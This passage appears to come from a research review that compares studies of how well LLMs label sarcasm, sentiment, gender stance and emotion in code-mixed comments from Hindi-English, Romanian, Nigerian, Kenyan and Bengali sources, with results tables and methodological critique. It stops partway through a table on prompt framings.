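*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used three existing tests whose answers do not depend on tone: answering questions about short passages, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each English sentence with gaps in place of nouns, then filled the gaps with Arabic, German, French or Chinese nouns from a translation of the same sentence. English still supplied the grammar. The researchers also put English nouns into text in the other four languages.

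All eight models in the study did worse on English text when it contained foreign nouns. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.66 with Arabic or German nouns, and to 0.67 with French or Chinese ones. When text in the other languages contained English nouns, scores mostly rose or stayed level. Mistral 7B's accuracy on Arabic text rose from 0.35 to 0.48 with English nouns.

| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
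|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

For every model in the table, both mixtures score lower than pure English and higher than pure Arabic. Mistral 7B's 0.35 on Arabic is not far above guessing on questions with three or four options, so mixing probably helped by adding English nouns it could interpret. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, gained almost nothing over its pure Arabic score. A researcher labeling Hindi-English comments has no English version to use instead, so the model's ability in Hindi may matter more than how far mixing lowers its English score.

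Mohamed and colleagues expected ungrammatical mixing to lower scores more, so they also replaced about 20% of the words at random. Scores were about the same as when they replaced nouns, and Llama 70B's were slightly higher. Nouns carry much of a question's content, which may be why replacing them lowered scores as much as replacing random words did, even though the sentences stayed grammatical.

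Attempts to undo the loss had mixed results. Telling the models that the text contained two languages raised Qwen 72B's score from 0.65 to 0.72 on English with Chinese nouns, but lowered Llama 70B's from 0.67 to 0.50. Since the nouns had not changed, a fall that large suggests the instruction disrupted how Llama answered. Training Llama 8B to write mixed sentences recovered 0.03 to 0.04 of a loss of up to 0.11.

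The study tests comprehension, not emotion or stance. A model can work out which river a passage describes and still miss that the writer is mocking the people who promised to clean it. The results are useful mainly for checking whether a model understands the facts in a mixed-language comment, because a model that misunderstands them is unlikely to get the tone right.

### Whose grammar the sentence follows

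Two studies from 2026 examined whether it matters which language supplies the grammar. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to mix English trivia questions with twelve other languages in four ways. One version kept English grammar, and another used the other language's grammar. Mixing lowered the scores of eleven models by an average of about 11% in relative terms. GPT-4.1, the strongest model, fell from 40.1 to 36.8 out of 100.

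The models did slightly better when the question kept English grammar, averaging 14.9 against 14.4 with the other language's grammar. Native speakers found the English-grammar questions less natural, rating them 2.99 on a scale from 1 to 5 against 3.88 for the others, so bilingual people are less likely to write the mixture that is easier for models. The gap was wider for French, where the ratings were 1.09 and 3.22 and annotators found nearly all of the questions with English grammar unnatural.

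In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used many of the same questions to look for the reason inside the models. "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" is an English question with a Korean book title in it, and "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?" is the reverse. For each mixed question, the researchers measured how similar the numbers the model computes internally were to those for the all-English question and for the fully translated one.

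anchor bias = similarity to the English version − similarity to the translated version

A positive value means the model represents the mixed question more like the English one. Across ten models, the value averaged +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for questions with the other language's grammar. Park and colleagues call this pull towards one language "anchoring".

The models' answers followed a similar pattern. Their average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 14.8 out of 100 for questions in English, 11.3 for mixed questions with English grammar, 8.7 for mixed questions with the other language's grammar, and 6.7 for fully translated questions. A few models, however, scored higher on the full translation than on the mixed questions with the other language's grammar.

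The two mixtures differ in their share of English words as well as their grammar, with English supplying about 59% of the words in one and 40% in the other. In two of the models, the gap in anchor bias remained when the researchers compared questions with similar shares of English, but they do not report whether the gap in answers did too. Changing the word order while keeping the same words affected how much closer a question was to one language than the other, but not which language it was closer to. There is better evidence that anchoring affects answers, because the answers improved when the researchers pushed the internal values for the non-English words towards those for the English words while the model processed the question.

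The flood comment, "Wah, kya development hai, road pe free swimming pool", has Hindi grammar. If these results carry over to sarcasm, a model will treat the comment more like Hindi than English, and skill at English sarcasm may help less than its English words suggest. Neither study tested this, because all the questions were factual.

### The effect of script

The effect of script on scores varied by model. Mohamed and colleagues put both Arabic and Chinese nouns into English knowledge questions, and in a separate test used French and German nouns, which are written in Latin script. Llama 70B scored higher with Arabic and Chinese (0.72 against 0.70), while Mistral 7B scored higher with French and German (0.56 against 0.53).

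Winata and colleagues compared scripts more closely by writing the same mixed questions in native script and in Latin letters for Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu. They found no overall advantage for either script, and GPT-4.1 scored 37.4 on Hindi in both. But particular models did much worse with one script than the other. GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 17.7 to 11.8 when Bengali was romanised and from 19.2 to 11.7 when Marathi was, but rose slightly for Urdu. Park and colleagues found that romanising Hindi more than tripled the difference in anchor bias between the two kinds of grammar, so changing the script can alter how a model represents a question even if its scores barely change.

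A program or model produced the romanised text in these tests. Its spelling is probably more regular than that of people typing on phones.

*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comment labelling, with seven tasks that included classifying the sentiment of product reviews and detecting toxic text. It mixed English with romanised Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three intensities. Claude Opus 4.6's average accuracy across all tasks fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% at the highest intensity. Sentiment held up best across the models, while most of them scored below 50% on toxicity.

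The experiment doesn't show that sentiment labels stay reliable when languages are mixed, because the sentiment reviews contained hardly any mixing. On an index where 0 means a single language, they averaged 0.09 at the highest mixing intensity, while the toxic texts averaged 0.98. One published example, "Foldable type of microphone with mic marrum micro sd card slot", has a single Tamil word, "marrum", which means "and". It is also labelled positive, although it describes the microphone without praising it. The scores need some caution too, because three different models have identical results to the last decimal, which is probably a copying error.

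### Satirical headlines in Hindi and English

Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, tested sarcasm detection. They took headlines from *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper, and *HuffPost*, an ordinary news site, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them into a mix of English and Hindi, with the Hindi in Devanagari. Both the original and translated headlines were labelled by source, with *The Onion* as sarcastic and *HuffPost* as not sarcastic. The test set had 1,172 headlines from each source, so guessing would score 50%.

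| Model | English headlines | Mixed headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.8% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 65.5% | 58.1% |
| Mistral | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| DistilBERT, trained on headlines | not reported | 83.9% |

The first four models are LLMs that were given an instruction but no examples. All of them did worse on the mixed headlines, by 7 to 17 percentage points. On these, Llama scored about as well as a model that gives every headline the same label. Majumder and Sen trained DistilBERT, a much smaller and older model, on 18,760 English headlines and then on 2,342 mixed ones. They conclude that a small trained model substantially outperforms LLMs on this task.

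Bad translations account for some of the fall. Two bilingual annotators checked 350 translations from this collection and a second one, and found 15% unsatisfactory. One *Onion* headline jokes that 300 million people in India have no electricity after the power grid is restored. The translation contains "after" twice, once in English and once in Hindi, which muddles the contradiction the joke depends on. If 15% of the headlines became impossible to judge and the rest stayed as easy as before, Phi 4 would drop from 69.5% to about 66.6%, which is roughly a third of its actual fall. Mixing languages could explain the rest, but so could translations that passed the check and were still less funny than the originals.

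The comparison with DistilBERT is less fair. DistilBERT was trained on thousands of labelled headlines from the same two publications, so it could learn what distinguishes *The Onion* from *HuffPost*, including differences that have nothing to do with sarcasm. Several of the ordinary headlines quoted in the paper are for lists of advice, such as "10 habits that make you look older", and a model that associated numbered lists with *HuffPost* would score higher without recognizing any sarcasm. In the last stage of training, DistilBERT also learned the style of Gemini's translations. Before that stage, it scored only 56.9% on the mixed headlines, less than Phi 4 and Gemma 3.

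The LLMs, by contrast, received a prompt that neither defined sarcasm nor mentioned satirical news. "Child's favorite restaurant also dad's favorite bar" is a good *Onion* headline, but many careful coders would not call it sarcastic. This mismatch between satire and sarcasm probably explains part of the weak English scores. A fairer comparison would give the LLMs the same training as DistilBERT, or test DistilBERT on sarcasm from a source outside its training data. None of the four LLMs was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in February 2026.

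In mixed text, Phi 4 missed only 69 of the 1,172 satirical headlines, but it also called 860 of the 1,172 ordinary ones sarcastic. At those error rates, a researcher using its labels would estimate that 75% of a collection was sarcastic when the true share was 10%.

### Romanian satire mixed in four ways

The most careful of these experiments is also the most recent. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, published in October, started with 13,873 sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news outlets. People had labelled each sentence as satirical or factual, so the labels did not simply record where it came from. The researchers inserted English, German, French or Italian by four methods:

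- Random replacement translated half of the words one by one.
- Phrase translation replaced key phrases.
- The dependency method used a grammatical analysis to find a complete part of the sentence and translated that.
- In the fourth method, Gemma 3 27B wrote the whole mixed sentence.

Together these produced more than 600,000 versions. The random method turned a phrase meaning "all in wood, Norwegian quality" into "Everything din wood, quality Norwegian". The dependency method's example seems more like something a person would write: "Cât să mai răbdăm, that we are not made of iron either!", where the first half means "How much more must we put up with".

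Four annotators judged 715 mixed versions of 50 sentences and kept 391, or 55%. They kept fewer than a fifth of the randomly mixed versions. The usual reason for rejection was poor switching between languages, and only 8% of rejections involved a lost or unclear label. So mixing usually preserved the label, even when the sentence sounded unnatural. But the annotators could see the original label, which may have swayed them.

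The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. On the full mixed test set, without task-specific training, the older open models scored between 37% and 55%, Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1% and GPT-5 mini scored 69.5%. The same models' results on the original Romanian suggest that mixing languages does not fully explain these scores.

| Model | All test sentences, Romanian only | All test sentences, mixed | The 50 sentences, Romanian only | The 391 retained versions |
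|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.3% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1% | 67.0% | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2% | 68.1% | 63.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3% | 69.5% | 60.1% | 59.6% |

Mixing languages lowered the scores of GPT-5 mini and Gemma 4 31B by only about two points. Most of their errors come from the difficulty of the satire. The older Gemma 3 27B lost 13 points, so mixing itself was a serious problem for it.

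Smădu and colleagues also note that the stronger models scored 6 to 10 points lower on the retained versions than on the full mixed set, and suggest that they overreact to patterns in the synthetic text. Most of the gap has a simpler explanation, based on the scores in the table. The 50 original sentences were already harder for the models in plain Romanian, probably by chance, and so were their mixed versions. GPT-6 Luna is an exception, because its score fell almost six points further. But 50 sentences are too few to measure such a difference reliably, since the standard error on a score near 60% is about seven points.

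More capable models did not clearly do better on the retained versions. GPT-5 scored 61.1% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. Missing information may partly explain this, because the models saw single sentences with placeholders in place of the names of people, places and organisations. One sentence labelled satirical consists of a placeholder for a person and the word "contemplative", so even a fluent reader of Romanian could not tell that it was satire.

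Gemma 3 27B had a bias toward labeling sentences satirical that macro-F1 does not show. It called 76% of the factual sentences satirical in plain Romanian, 87% with the dependency method and 98% with random mixing. The model apparently treated odd language as a sign of satire. GPT-5 mini's false alarm rate stayed between 26% and 30% whatever the method, although it missed more satire in randomly mixed text.

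A small drop in macro-F1 can come with a sizeable bias. On mixed sentences written by Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B scored only 1.2 points lower than on plain Romanian, but its false alarm rate rose from 37.5% to 47.0% and its miss rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7%. If 10% of the sentences in a Romanian collection and in a mixed one were satirical, the model would label 42% of the first and 51% of the second as satirical, a gap caused entirely by its errors.

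Training on labelled examples raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 68.1% to 77.5% on the full mixed set and from 61.8% to 72.6% on the retained versions. But training on Romanian alone raised its score on plain Romanian nearly as much, from 70.2% to 78.3%, so the model probably learned mostly to recognise satire as these outlets write it and these coders label it. Gemma 3 27B gained 38 points on mixed text and 24 on plain Romanian, so it probably also learned to stop treating mixing as satire. Smădu and colleagues cite earlier work in which satire detectors had learned to recognise the publication, and their own training and test sentences come from the same collection.

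### How close synthetic mixing comes to real comments

How closely artificial mixing resembles natural code-switching depends on the languages and the method. In the study by Winata and colleagues, native speakers rated the best Hindi-English questions 4.93 out of 5 for naturalness, but the best questions mixing English with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, 2.71. Poor imitation can bias a test in either direction. Random replacement makes mixing look more harmful than it is. In the Romanian study, it lowered macro-F1 by nine points on average, while the dependency method usually lowered it by less than three. Keeping English grammar has the opposite effect, because models handle the resulting text better than the mixtures people prefer.

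Synthetic mixed text differs most from real comments in where the switches fall. A commenter may switch languages to quote somebody or to mock official language, as the flood commenter perhaps does with "development". When a program replaces nouns, key phrases or random words, the switches serve no such purpose, so these tests don't measure whether a model can use a switch as a clue to sarcasm. Even an LLM told to write natural mixed text is rewording a sentence whose author chose its tone in one language.

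The source texts also differ from comments. American headlines, encyclopaedic questions and Romanian news sentences contain few in-jokes, little slang and no replies to other users. Annotators for Winata and colleagues pointed out that informal Hindi-English is mostly written in Latin letters, but Majumder and Sen tested text in Devanagari. Das and colleagues used Latin letters, but acknowledge that their method may underrepresent phonetic spelling and mixing within a word, such as an English verb with a Hindi ending.

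A researcher choosing a model can still use synthetic mixing to find some faults with little effort. She could mix languages in a few hundred labelled comments from her own project and check whether the false alarm rate rises, as it did for Gemma 3 27B. A large rise would be a good reason to reject the model, but the absence of a rise would be weaker evidence in its favour, because naturally mixed comments contain difficulties that synthetic ones lack.

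The experiment could also run in reverse. Bilingual coders would rewrite real mixed comments in a single language and label both versions separately. The rewriting would lose some tone, but comparing the two labels would show where. The mixed versions would contain only switches that the commenters had chosen to make.

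## Multilingual comments labelled by local coders

Studies of real comments avoid the unnatural language switches of synthetic text, but only someone who knows the languages in a comment can supply its reference label. The results therefore depend heavily on who the coders are and which languages they know.

### Gender in comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, collected 9,600 comments from popular YouTube channels, 3,200 each for India, Kenya and Nigeria. For each country, 1,500 comments contained a word from a locally reviewed list of gender-related terms, 1,500 came at random from all the comments, and 200 contained none of the listed words. About 32% of the Indian comments, 40% of the Kenyan ones and 30% of the Nigerian ones mix languages. These shares are approximate because GPT-5 Nano identified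 the languages.

Three coders from the relevant country labelled each comment separately, in two steps. They first decided whether it referred to gender, for instance through a pronoun, a family role or a slur. If it did, they judged whether it used gender negatively, positively or neutrally, or answered "unsure". Koch and colleagues call this second judgement "evaluative stance", though it is not a stance towards a named target and can differ from the comment's tone. One Nigerian viewer wrote "i almost cried but hard man no dey cry" and gave the film 10 out of 10. The comment is good-humoured and favours the film, but its label is negative because, under the guidelines, restrictive ideas of manhood count as harmful.

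Some comments are sarcastic. One Indian commenter writes that a woman has the disease of feminism and ends with "wah wah", the same mock applause as in the flood comment. Under the guidelines, sarcasm counts as negative if it reinforces a harmful stereotype, but the coders did not mark sarcasm separately, so the data cannot be used to measure how often a model missed it.

The coders agreed much less in Nigeria than in the other two countries.

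| Country | Krippendorff's alpha, first step | Krippendorff's alpha, second step | Gender-related comments with no majority on the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.80 | 0.83 | 14 of 1,470 (1.0%) |
| Kenya | 0.79 | 0.72 | 42 of 1,350 (3.1%) |
| Nigeria | 0.54 | 0.49 | 306 of 1,623 (18.9%) |

The Nigerian coders disagreed about phrases such as "man must hustle", "big boy" and the Igbo *nwanyi oma* ("good woman"). "Man must hustle" could describe how men live, encourage a tired friend, or repeat the stereotype that men have to be the earners. Koch and colleagues treat such disagreements as evidence that the comments are ambiguous, not simply as coding errors.

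That is a fair description of these phrases, but it can't explain the whole gap, because the Nigerian coders also agreed less on the first step, where they only had to decide whether a comment refers to gender. Language may have contributed. The three Nigerian coders reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba. None listed Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin, which appear in 7% and 18% of the Nigerian comments, although they may well know more Pidgin than they listed. They could use a translation tool, but a translation such as "good woman" does not show whether the phrase is praise or a remark about how women should behave. However, the Indian coders agreed most, although Tamil appears in 11% of their comments and they reported only partial knowledge of Indian languages other than Hindi and Bengali.

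The coders may also have worked fast. Koch and colleagues report 10 to 12 hours of work per coder, which is 11 to 14 seconds per comment if those hours cover all 3,200 comments.

### Finding the topic and judging it

Koch and colleagues gave four LLMs the label definitions but no examples. They also trained two smaller models, SetFit and XLM-RoBERTa, on the coders' labels, and tested each only on comments it had not been trained on. The table gives F1 scores. The scores for the first step, the second step overall and both steps together are averages over the classes.

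| | SetFit | XLM-RoBERTa | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step: is gender mentioned? | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Second step: negative | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Second step: neutral | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Second step: positive | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Second step: overall | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
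| Both steps together | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

All six models were better at finding references to gender than at classifying them. Gemma and Llama found references nearly as well as GPT-5 Nano but seldom recognised when one was neutral. Koch and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training these models to detect harm makes them read judgement into plain description.

One Kenyan commenter calls a song perfect for the movement against the killing of women. The coders labelled the comment positive, but it shares much of its vocabulary with hostile ones. Koch and colleagues report that supportive comments were most often misread as negative, an error that would count opponents of violence against women as hostile to women.

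Koch and colleagues emphasise that SetFit, a cheap model that runs locally, matched or beat GPT-5.4. SetFit led by three points on the second step, but that score covers only comments the coders had already found to be about gender. When the models had to do both steps, as they would in a real project, GPT-5.4 was one point ahead.

On the random comments alone, SetFit has a much larger lead over GPT-5.4 on the second step, with an F1 of 0.64 against 0.53. These comments are more representative of an ordinary thread. Among those that mention gender and have an agreed label, 67% are neutral and 18% negative, compared with 40% and 46% in the full collection. F1 depends on how common each class is, so this difference may explain part of GPT-5.4's drop from 0.64. However, SetFit's score fell by only three points under the same change.

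The comparison also leaves out the labelling work needed to train the classifier. A SetFit model trained within one country learned from roughly 2,560 comments, each labelled by three people. Researchers cannot avoid that work by using a classifier trained on other countries, because SetFit's overall score on the second step fell from 0.70 to 0.47 when it was trained on two countries and tested on the third. GPT-5.4 needed no training, and Koch and colleagues did not try to improve its prompt. GPT-5.4 is also older than the GPT-6 models in the Romanian satire test, and this comparison included no GPT-6 model.

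### Scores by country and language

Koch and colleagues published separate country scores only for SetFit and GPT-5 Nano. On the second step, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.55 in India, 0.56 in Kenya and 0.57 in Nigeria, while SetFit scored 0.64 in both India and Kenya and 0.68 in Nigeria. Nigeria has the highest scores even though its coders agreed least. One likely reason is that the test excluded comments without a majority label, which removed nearly a fifth of Nigeria's gender-related comments, presumably including many of the hardest.

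The scores also differ by language. These are the overall F1 scores for the second step:

| | English only | Mixed | One local language | Languages not on the country's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

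For every model except Gemma, results on mixed comments fall between those on English comments and those on comments in a single local language, the same order as in the tests that swapped nouns between English and Arabic. But each column here contains different comments, so the gaps may reflect what people write about in each language as well as the language itself. The breakdown omits GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four LLMs, so its performance on mixed comments is unknown.

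Weaker performance in local languages can bias totals if people use those languages more for some opinions than for others. *EnTaCs* (Bontempo, 2026) analysed 35,650 romanised YouTube comments in Tamil and English and found that positive comments averaged 34.3% English, compared with 24.8% for negative ones. A model that labels English more accurately than Tamil would therefore tend to make more mistakes on the negative comments. Bontempo did not test whether LLMs do this, but researchers could check by comparing a model's miss rates for positive and negative comments.

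### Bengali sarcasm and the default answer

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, May 2026) covers more than 58,000 comments, mostly in Bengali with some English words, from six platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The researchers split the comments between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and had all four label a shared fifth. Each comment received a topic, a sentiment, and a yes or no for hate speech and for sarcasm. GENDIS has a separate "unsure" label for its coders, but the instructions in this study told annotators to use the ordinary labels "other", "neutral" and "no" in unclear cases.

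People then labelled 500 of the comments using the same criteria, including the same defaults. The paper does not report how many coders there were or how closely they agreed.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Negative sentiment | 90 | 231 | 23 | 19 | 29 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 470 | 460 |
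| Positive sentiment | 94 | 96 | 31 | 11 | 11 |

Pramanik and colleagues report that the models missed 75% of the sarcastic comments on average, and about 80% of the hateful ones. The sarcasm figure is based on only 35 comments, so for a single model the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

The miss rates behind this average also differ widely between models. Gemini flagged only two comments, so it missed at least 94% of the sarcasm. An average miss rate of 75% means that the four models together made 35 correct detections. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini flagged only 21 comments between them, so Claude must have found at least 14 of the 35 sarcastic comments and missed at most 60%. Claude flagged 33 comments in total, close to the coders' 35, but not necessarily the same ones.

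On the shared fifth of the collection, the models' Fleiss' kappa for sarcasm was −0.001, although all four answered "no" on about 96% of the comments. The published agreement figures imply that the models flagged about 1% of these comments as sarcastic on average. Two models that each flagged a random 1% would agree on 98% of the comments, nearly always on "no", and pairs of the four models agreed about that often. The four models never all flagged the same comment, and when one flagged a comment, the other three nearly always answered "no".

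Errors like these persist if researchers use the labels to train other models. Pramanik and colleagues trained classifiers on the LLMs' labels and tested some of them against the 500 human-labelled comments. The three sarcasm classifiers they reported had accuracies of 93% or 94% and an F1 of 0.48 averaged over the two classes. A classifier that labelled every comment "not sarcastic" would have an accuracy of 93% and the same F1.

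### Whether the instruction caused the misses

Pramanik and colleagues call the pattern "instruction-induced label collapse" and attribute it more to the default rule than to weaknesses in particular models. Their experiment cannot establish this, because no condition removed the rule. A model may have answered "no" because it detected possible sarcasm but was uncertain, or because it detected only the literal meaning. Running the same models on the same comments with and without the rule would help to separate these explanations.

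The study's results also suggest that if the default rule is responsible, it affects some annotators much more than others. Claude received the same instruction but used "neutral" much less often than people did, and labelled more than twice as many comments negative. The people also followed the rule and still found 35 sarcastic comments.

Other parts of the set-up could have had the same effect. The models' prompt also included the instruction to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate", and the paper does not report whether the human coders saw that line. The researchers gave each model a whole spreadsheet of comments to label instead of sending one comment at a time. A chat assistant given a long file may write a short program that sorts the comments by keyword, which would give most of them the default label. The paper does not rule this out, and it names no model versions, so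 nobody can repeat the test exactly.

Some comments are also labelled sarcastic for no obvious reason. One published example reads like an ordinary news headline about customers of the online shop Evaly who could not get their money back.

It remains plausible that models label such comments poorly because they lack the ability. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 older models on 5,000 Bengali comments, using six labels for hateful or harmless speech. GPT-4o mini, for example, had an F1 of only 0.42 in the category for politicians. Several labels overlap, such as "offensive", "harassment" and "harmful", which probably lowered the scores, but the models clearly struggled.

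An earlier test suggests that ChatGPT does not always avoid labelling comments as sarcastic. In *Leveraging ChatGPT and XLM-RoBERTa for Sarcasm Detection in Dravidian Code-Mixed Languages*, written for a 2024 competition, Chanda, Tewari and colleagues asked an unnamed version of ChatGPT to label social media comments as sarcastic or non-sarcastic. They compared it with XLM-RoBERTa, which they had trained on thousands of labelled comments. In both Tamil-English and Malayalam-English, the F1 averaged over both classes was 0.74 for the trained model and about 0.64 for ChatGPT.

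| | Tamil-English | Malayalam-English |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the test | 6,338 | 2,826 |
| Share that is sarcastic | 27% | 18% |
| Sarcasm found by ChatGPT | 49% | 44% |
| Sarcasm found by XLM-RoBERTa | 57% | 61% |
| ChatGPT's F1 for the sarcastic class | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| XLM-RoBERTa's F1 for the sarcastic class | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The scores for the sarcastic class alone are much lower than the averages. Calling every comment sarcastic would give an F1 of 0.43 in Tamil-English and 0.31 in Malayalam-English, and ChatGPT did only somewhat better. It missed about half of the sarcastic comments but wrongly labelled at least as many others sarcastic, so it did not underestimate how common sarcasm was. Its precision and recall imply that it called about 28% of the Tamil-English comments sarcastic, when the true share was 27%, and about 22% of the Malayalam-English ones, when the true share was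 18%.

In the Bengali study, ChatGPT flagged a third as many comments as people did. The default rule might explain this difference, but so might the language, the model version or the spreadsheet. Chanda and colleagues also removed punctuation before testing, which may have deleted some of the exclamation marks and trailing dots that signal sarcasm.

### Sentiment in Nairobi group chats

LLMs have done much better on sentiment in another collection of code-switched messages. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) used 6,197 WhatsApp messages from health groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi. The messages combine English, Swahili and Sheng, an urban slang. Two Kenyans aged 20 to 24 labelled them positive, negative or neutral and disagreed on only 76. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4-32k and Mistral 7B both had an average F1 of 0.90 on the messages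 where the two labellers agreed. Llama 3 8B had an F1 of only 0.51 on the negative messages.

These high scores come from a fairly easy set, since about three-quarters of the agreed messages are neutral. The 76 disputed messages are more like the cases that are difficult elsewhere. In one, a member asks, "Hello, guys yani mko tu na mmenyamaza??", roughly "Hello, so you're all online and keeping quiet?" One coder read this as disappointment and labelled it negative, while the other read it as curiosity and labelled it neutral. Ochieng and colleagues note that the tone may be sarcastic.

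Models with similar scores did not necessarily make similar decisions, even on the agreed messages. The kappa between GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B was only 0.48. A researcher who switched from one to the other halfway through a project could therefore see a change in sentiment caused by the switch.

### Emotion labels on naturally mixed comments

There is much less evidence on emotion, and almost none of it covers current models. The main resource for Nigerian Pidgin is *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection in 28 languages that includes 6,218 Pidgin texts from news and social media. Three fluent speakers labelled each text with any of six emotions, or neutral, according to what they thought most people would say the speaker felt. A comment entirely in Pidgin is not code-switched, because Pidgin is a language in its own right. But it raises a similar difficulty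 for a model, because much of Pidgin's vocabulary comes from English and familiar English words can have unfamiliar meanings.

In *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection*, Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, on nine of these languages, including Pidgin. Each system called its model three times per text and either combined three separate answers by vote or had later calls revise earlier answers. The average F1 was between 0.41 and 0.47 without extra training, and between 0.50 and 0.53 after training on labelled examples. These averages are weak evidence about Pidgin in particular, since the other eight languages range from Mandarin to Zulu.

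*Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026) is the only study covered here that tests a recent model on Pidgin emotions. It sorts more than 550 Pidgin examples into 16 categories. Some have no close equivalent in Ekman's list, such as "hustle fatigue", the exhaustion of a long economic struggle, and "forming", a show of not caring. In a pilot with one example per category, GPT-5.5 labelled 7 of 16 correctly. A sample that small is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The pilot also ran in a chat window, where earlier questions may have influenced later answers, and Okoye has not yet measured how well coders agree on the categories.

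Okoye's categories also make some errors hard to interpret. "Joy", "celebration" and "pride" overlap, and GPT-5.5 often confused them. Sarcasm is a separate category, although a sarcastic writer can also be angry or contemptuous. The phrase "You don try well well" ("You have done very well") counts as celebration when said to a new graduate, sarcasm to a mechanic who has damaged a car, and contempt to a politician who has broken campaign promises. Without knowing who is being addressed, neither a Nigerian reader nor a model could reliably choose between these labels.

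There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which an LLM assigns emotion labels to Hindi-English comments as people wrote them. Annotators wrote most of the Hindi sentences in BRIGHTER for the collection, on topics such as family, and ChatGPT generated some of the rest, so BRIGHTER does not provide such a test. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language resources, lists Hindi-English emotion collections from 2018 and 2020, before LLM annotators were in use. In *IASBS at SemEval-2024 Task 10*, Tareh, Mohandesi and Ansari (2024) worked on emotions in Hindi-English dialogue from the television comedy *Sarabhai vs Sarabhai*, but the lines were scripted rather than comments, and they used GPT-4 to translate them.

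The same gap exists for Tagalog-English. *Batayan* (2025), a set of Filipino tests for LLMs, notes that natural Filipino text, including social media posts, contains some switching between the two languages. BRIGHTER does not include Tagalog, and no recent study seems to have compared an LLM's emotion labels with those of Filipino coders on mixed comments. A researcher working with either language pair would have to label a sample of the project's comments to measure how well a current model does.

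## Experiments that change the prompt

When a model labels a sample of comments badly, the easiest fix to try is a different prompt. A researcher can change the model's assigned role, the definitions, the list of labels or the examples, or ask the model to reason before it answers. If the comments and the model stay the same, any systematic change in the labels comes from the prompt.

### Four framings of the same tweets

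Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave six tasks from the TweetEval collection to three open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 billion parameters. The tasks were hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony, with between 280 and 860 tweets each. Every model labelled every tweet at temperature zero under four framings:

- The neutral prompt told the model that it was labelling social media text for a research dataset.
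- The safety prompt described the model as a responsible assistant, committed to safety and fairness, whose alignment with human values was under evaluation.
- The depersonalised prompt called the model a deterministic classification function and told it not to give opinions.
- The reasoning prompt told the model to reason briefly and then give one label.

According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets in the stance task were against abortion, and 43.0% of those in the hate-speech task were hateful. The table gives each model's estimates of these two percentages.

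| Framing | Against abortion: Zephyr | Against abortion: Mistral | Against abortion: Qwen | Hate speech: Zephyr | Hate speech: Mistral | Hate speech: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
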